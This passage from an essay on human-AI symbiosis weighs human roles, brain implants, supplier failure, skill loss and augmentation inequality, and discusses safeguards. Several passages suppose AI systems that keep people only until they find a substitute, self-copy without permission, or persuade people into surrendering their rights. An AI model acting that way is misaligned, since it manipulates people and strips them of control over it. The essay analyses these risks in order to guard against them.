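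People could become indispensable in the same way and still lose control. Suppose AI systems needed human judgment for one narrow task, such as recognising which foods taste good. They would have a reason to keep people alive, but also to breed or train them for tasting and to discourage anything that distracted them from it. According to the German science news service idw, Rainey accepts that the parts lost some autonomy in many of life's great transitions, but says these transitions led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, the whole organism gains that stability, which does little for the parts that lost autonomy.

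Humans may not stay indispensable, either. The ancestors of the gut microbe *Monocercomonoides* had mitochondria, but it has none. It gets energy in another way, and genes it acquired from bacteria do the one essential job for which it still needed mitochondria. AI systems would likewise need people only until they found a substitute. They now depend on people to build power stations and chip factories, but companies are trying to automate this work.

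The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* reports that Rainey (2026) has also considered whether a lineage could produce a new component from within itself and later absorb it. AI fits this pattern better than it fits the merger of two microbes, because people made AI. The pattern also suggests a more hopeful comparison, in which AI is the mitochondrion and people keep the role of the nucleus. Which side holds that role would depend on which can replace, copy and redesign the other. People can currently do this to AI, but complex AI systems can't do it to people. Laws could try to keep it that way, for example by banning AI systems from copying themselves without permission.

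The fig tree in Licklider's example is in a better position than a mitochondrion because, although it needs the insect, it remains a separate organism with its own seeds. If people want to depend on machines without becoming parts of them, they should likewise keep farms, schools and governments that can work for some time without AI. These would cost money and look wasteful in most years, but they would give people some bargaining power, since someone who can leave a partnership usually gets better treatment within it.

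### Roles that don't require being the best

Delegation, coupling and mutual dependence all leave it unclear what people would actually do. A person's role can rest on skill, but also on authority, ownership or other people's wish to deal with a human. Different things hold each kind of role in place:

| Basis of the role | Example | What would keep it in place | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
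| Skill | Finding mistakes that AI misses | People improve on the best available team of machines | More capable or more varied AI |
| Authority | Voting, judging a trial, agreeing to surgery | Enforced laws, and people who can refuse | Repeal, or people who approve everything |
| Ownership | Living on shares in AI companies | Courts and governments that honour property | Seizure of property, or having none to begin with |
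| Wish for a human | Playing sport, leading worship, being a friend | People who care who does it and can afford it | New tastes, or imitations that nobody can detect |

The experiments on teams suggest that roles based on skill will shrink as AI improves. Ownership can give people an income whatever their abilities, but it depends on institutions that may weaken once nobody needs human workers. Authority and people's preference for dealing with a human matter more to the case for partial symbiosis, because better machines don't automatically remove either.

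Authority is the right to decide. A patient can refuse an operation even if every doctor and every AI system recommends it. Voters don't have to show that they understand economics better than anyone else. The law gives patients and voters these rights because the decisions affect them, which will remain true however intelligent machines become.

But people can keep a legal right after they have stopped using it. If a judge has to approve 200 AI-written rulings in an eight-hour day, they have less than two and a half minutes for each and will probably sign nearly all of them. A law could limit the judge to ten rulings a day, which would leave 48 minutes for each, but the courts would need 20 times as many judges. A rich society could afford this, and a divorce case can usually wait a week, but human authority will be much harder to keep in air defence, where decisions can't wait 48 minutes.

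Buterin's example of the eight-year-old also raises a problem for authority, because a machine that is much better at persuasion could talk people into giving up their rights one at a time. People already protect one another from salespeople with cooling-off periods, independent advice and rules against signing away certain rights. Similar rules could require several people to agree before an important power passes to AI, or make every such transfer expire unless voters renew it. These rules would slow a persuasive machine down, but they might not stop one that had years to persuade everyone.

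Authority has also usually depended on other people's obedience. Buterin noted that people who refused to obey orders have prevented nuclear wars and saved lives during atrocities. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler no longer has to worry about such refusals. A rule that only a human may order the use of force would then protect ordinary people only if it required many humans to take part, since otherwise one person could command the whole army.

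Some roles exist because people want a human in them, and in chess these roles have survived machines that play better. People still watch human championships to see what a person can do, so a player who secretly uses an engine is cheating, and a player with an engine in their head would be too. Other such roles may favour people with little or no augmentation, since someone who wants a human friend may not want an AI system choosing the friend's words.

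Such roles also need customers with money to spend. Suppose machines produce all the goods, and 100 people each receive $50,000 a year from investments. If they spend 30% of it on human services, they can pay 30 workers $50,000 each. If one person receives the whole $5 million, that person may not want to hire 30 workers, and the other 99 have no investment income to hire anyone. This work would therefore go well with widely spread ownership, but it would be a poor substitute for it.

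Most of these lasting roles, such as voter, owner and priest, don't require implants. Augmentation would be most useful for helping people understand enough of what AI is doing to say no when it matters. That is much easier than matching the machines, but people would have to accept the drawbacks of augmentation.

### Tampering

Anyone who depends on an implant has to trust that its signals are genuine. With an implant that writes to the brain, the greatest fear is that someone could take over the person's mind. Present technology is far from making this possible, because electrodes affect neurons crudely. Kozai (2026) explains in *Aren't you worried about mind control?* that when researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch in the hand, people feel buzzing at one electrode, tapping at the next and cooling at another. Stimulating the visual area makes people see separate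 spots that don't form a picture.

An attacker could do more harm sooner by changing what an implant sends out. By altering the software in a speech decoder, they could make a patient seem to agree to a payment the patient never intended. The patient might notice the wrong words, but a listener on the phone wouldn't know whom to believe. Companies could reduce the risk by asking patients to confirm important actions in a second way, such as with an eye movement.

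Implants can also reveal information about their users. In a 2026 article carried by SoylentNews, the researcher Anna Wexler says that neural data can't really expose private thoughts yet, and that whatever they do reveal is available by other means. Several American states have nevertheless passed laws to protect such data. Writing these laws early makes sense, because companies will resist them more once they make money from the data. The worst case is a government that reads its citizens' reactions to its leaders, which could make organised opposition almost impossible.

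### Suppliers and lost skills

People who rely on an implant or an AI assistant also rely on the company behind it. The company may raise its prices, stop updating the software or go out of business. Around 2020, Second Sight ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting its retinal implant, the Argus II. Some blind people then had a device in their eye that nobody would repair. Tu writes that the harms reported in studies of brain implants include losing functions that users have come to depend on, and proposes that doctors plan for the end of a device's use as well as for the operation to implant it.

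Buterin would like an open-source movement to lead interface development, so that outsiders could check the code and no single company controlled it. If a supplier closed, another group could maintain the software, but patients might still need a surgeon or a replacement for a broken electrode. Regulators could require companies to set aside money for these before selling implants.

Reliance on machines can also weaken the skills people need when the machines fail. Licklider wanted people to handle very unlikely situations, and noted that many small probabilities can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of emergency, each with a one in 10,000 chance of happening on a given day. Something will go wrong on nearly one day in ten, but each kind of emergency will happen only about once in 27 years. The person on duty will often have to act, and will almost never have seen the problem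 before.

Practice can help. Airlines train pilots in simulators for failures that most will never meet in the air, and a company could make its staff do some of their work without AI each month. But practice takes time away from production, so competing companies will be tempted to cut it. Practice also won't help with tasks that have become too difficult for any human.

### Who gets augmented

Augmentation might protect some people from machines while making others worse off. According to SoylentNews, D. Scott Phoenix told the TED 2026 audience that a colleague would get a brain chip first and everyone else would eventually give in. He compared those who resist to people who held out against smartphones. Susan Schneider called the idea that people must merge with AI to survive "very twisted".

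Phoenix may be right about the pressure, but pressure to adopt something doesn't show that people will be better off with it. Suppose ten lawyers want the same promotion, and an implant makes each of them 20% faster. The first to get one has an advantage. After all ten have had surgery, their chances are the same as before, and each has taken the medical risk. Their clients may benefit from the faster work, but if AI can do most of it for a fraction of the price, the lawyers have gained very little security. A law forbidding employers to favour people with implants could prevent this race within one country, although firms abroad might ignore it.

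The effect on inequality would depend largely on the price. If an implant cost $100,000 and raised someone's earnings by 20%, a person earning $200,000 a year would recover the cost in two and a half years, while someone earning $20,000 would need 25 years. The richer person would have more to spend on the next improvement. Buterin points out that access to AI is already unequal, because some people can't use ChatGPT. But a government can give the public access to software much faster than surgeons can operate on millions of people.

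A small augmented group might also use its advantage to govern everyone else. Its members could be more thoughtful than today's leaders, but niplav warns that greater intelligence might come without greater wisdom, and that power could corrupt them. People without implants would then have avoided rule by machines only by accepting rule by a few enhanced humans. To prevent this, voters would need to keep the right to remove those leaders, even if they couldn't follow the leaders' reasoning.
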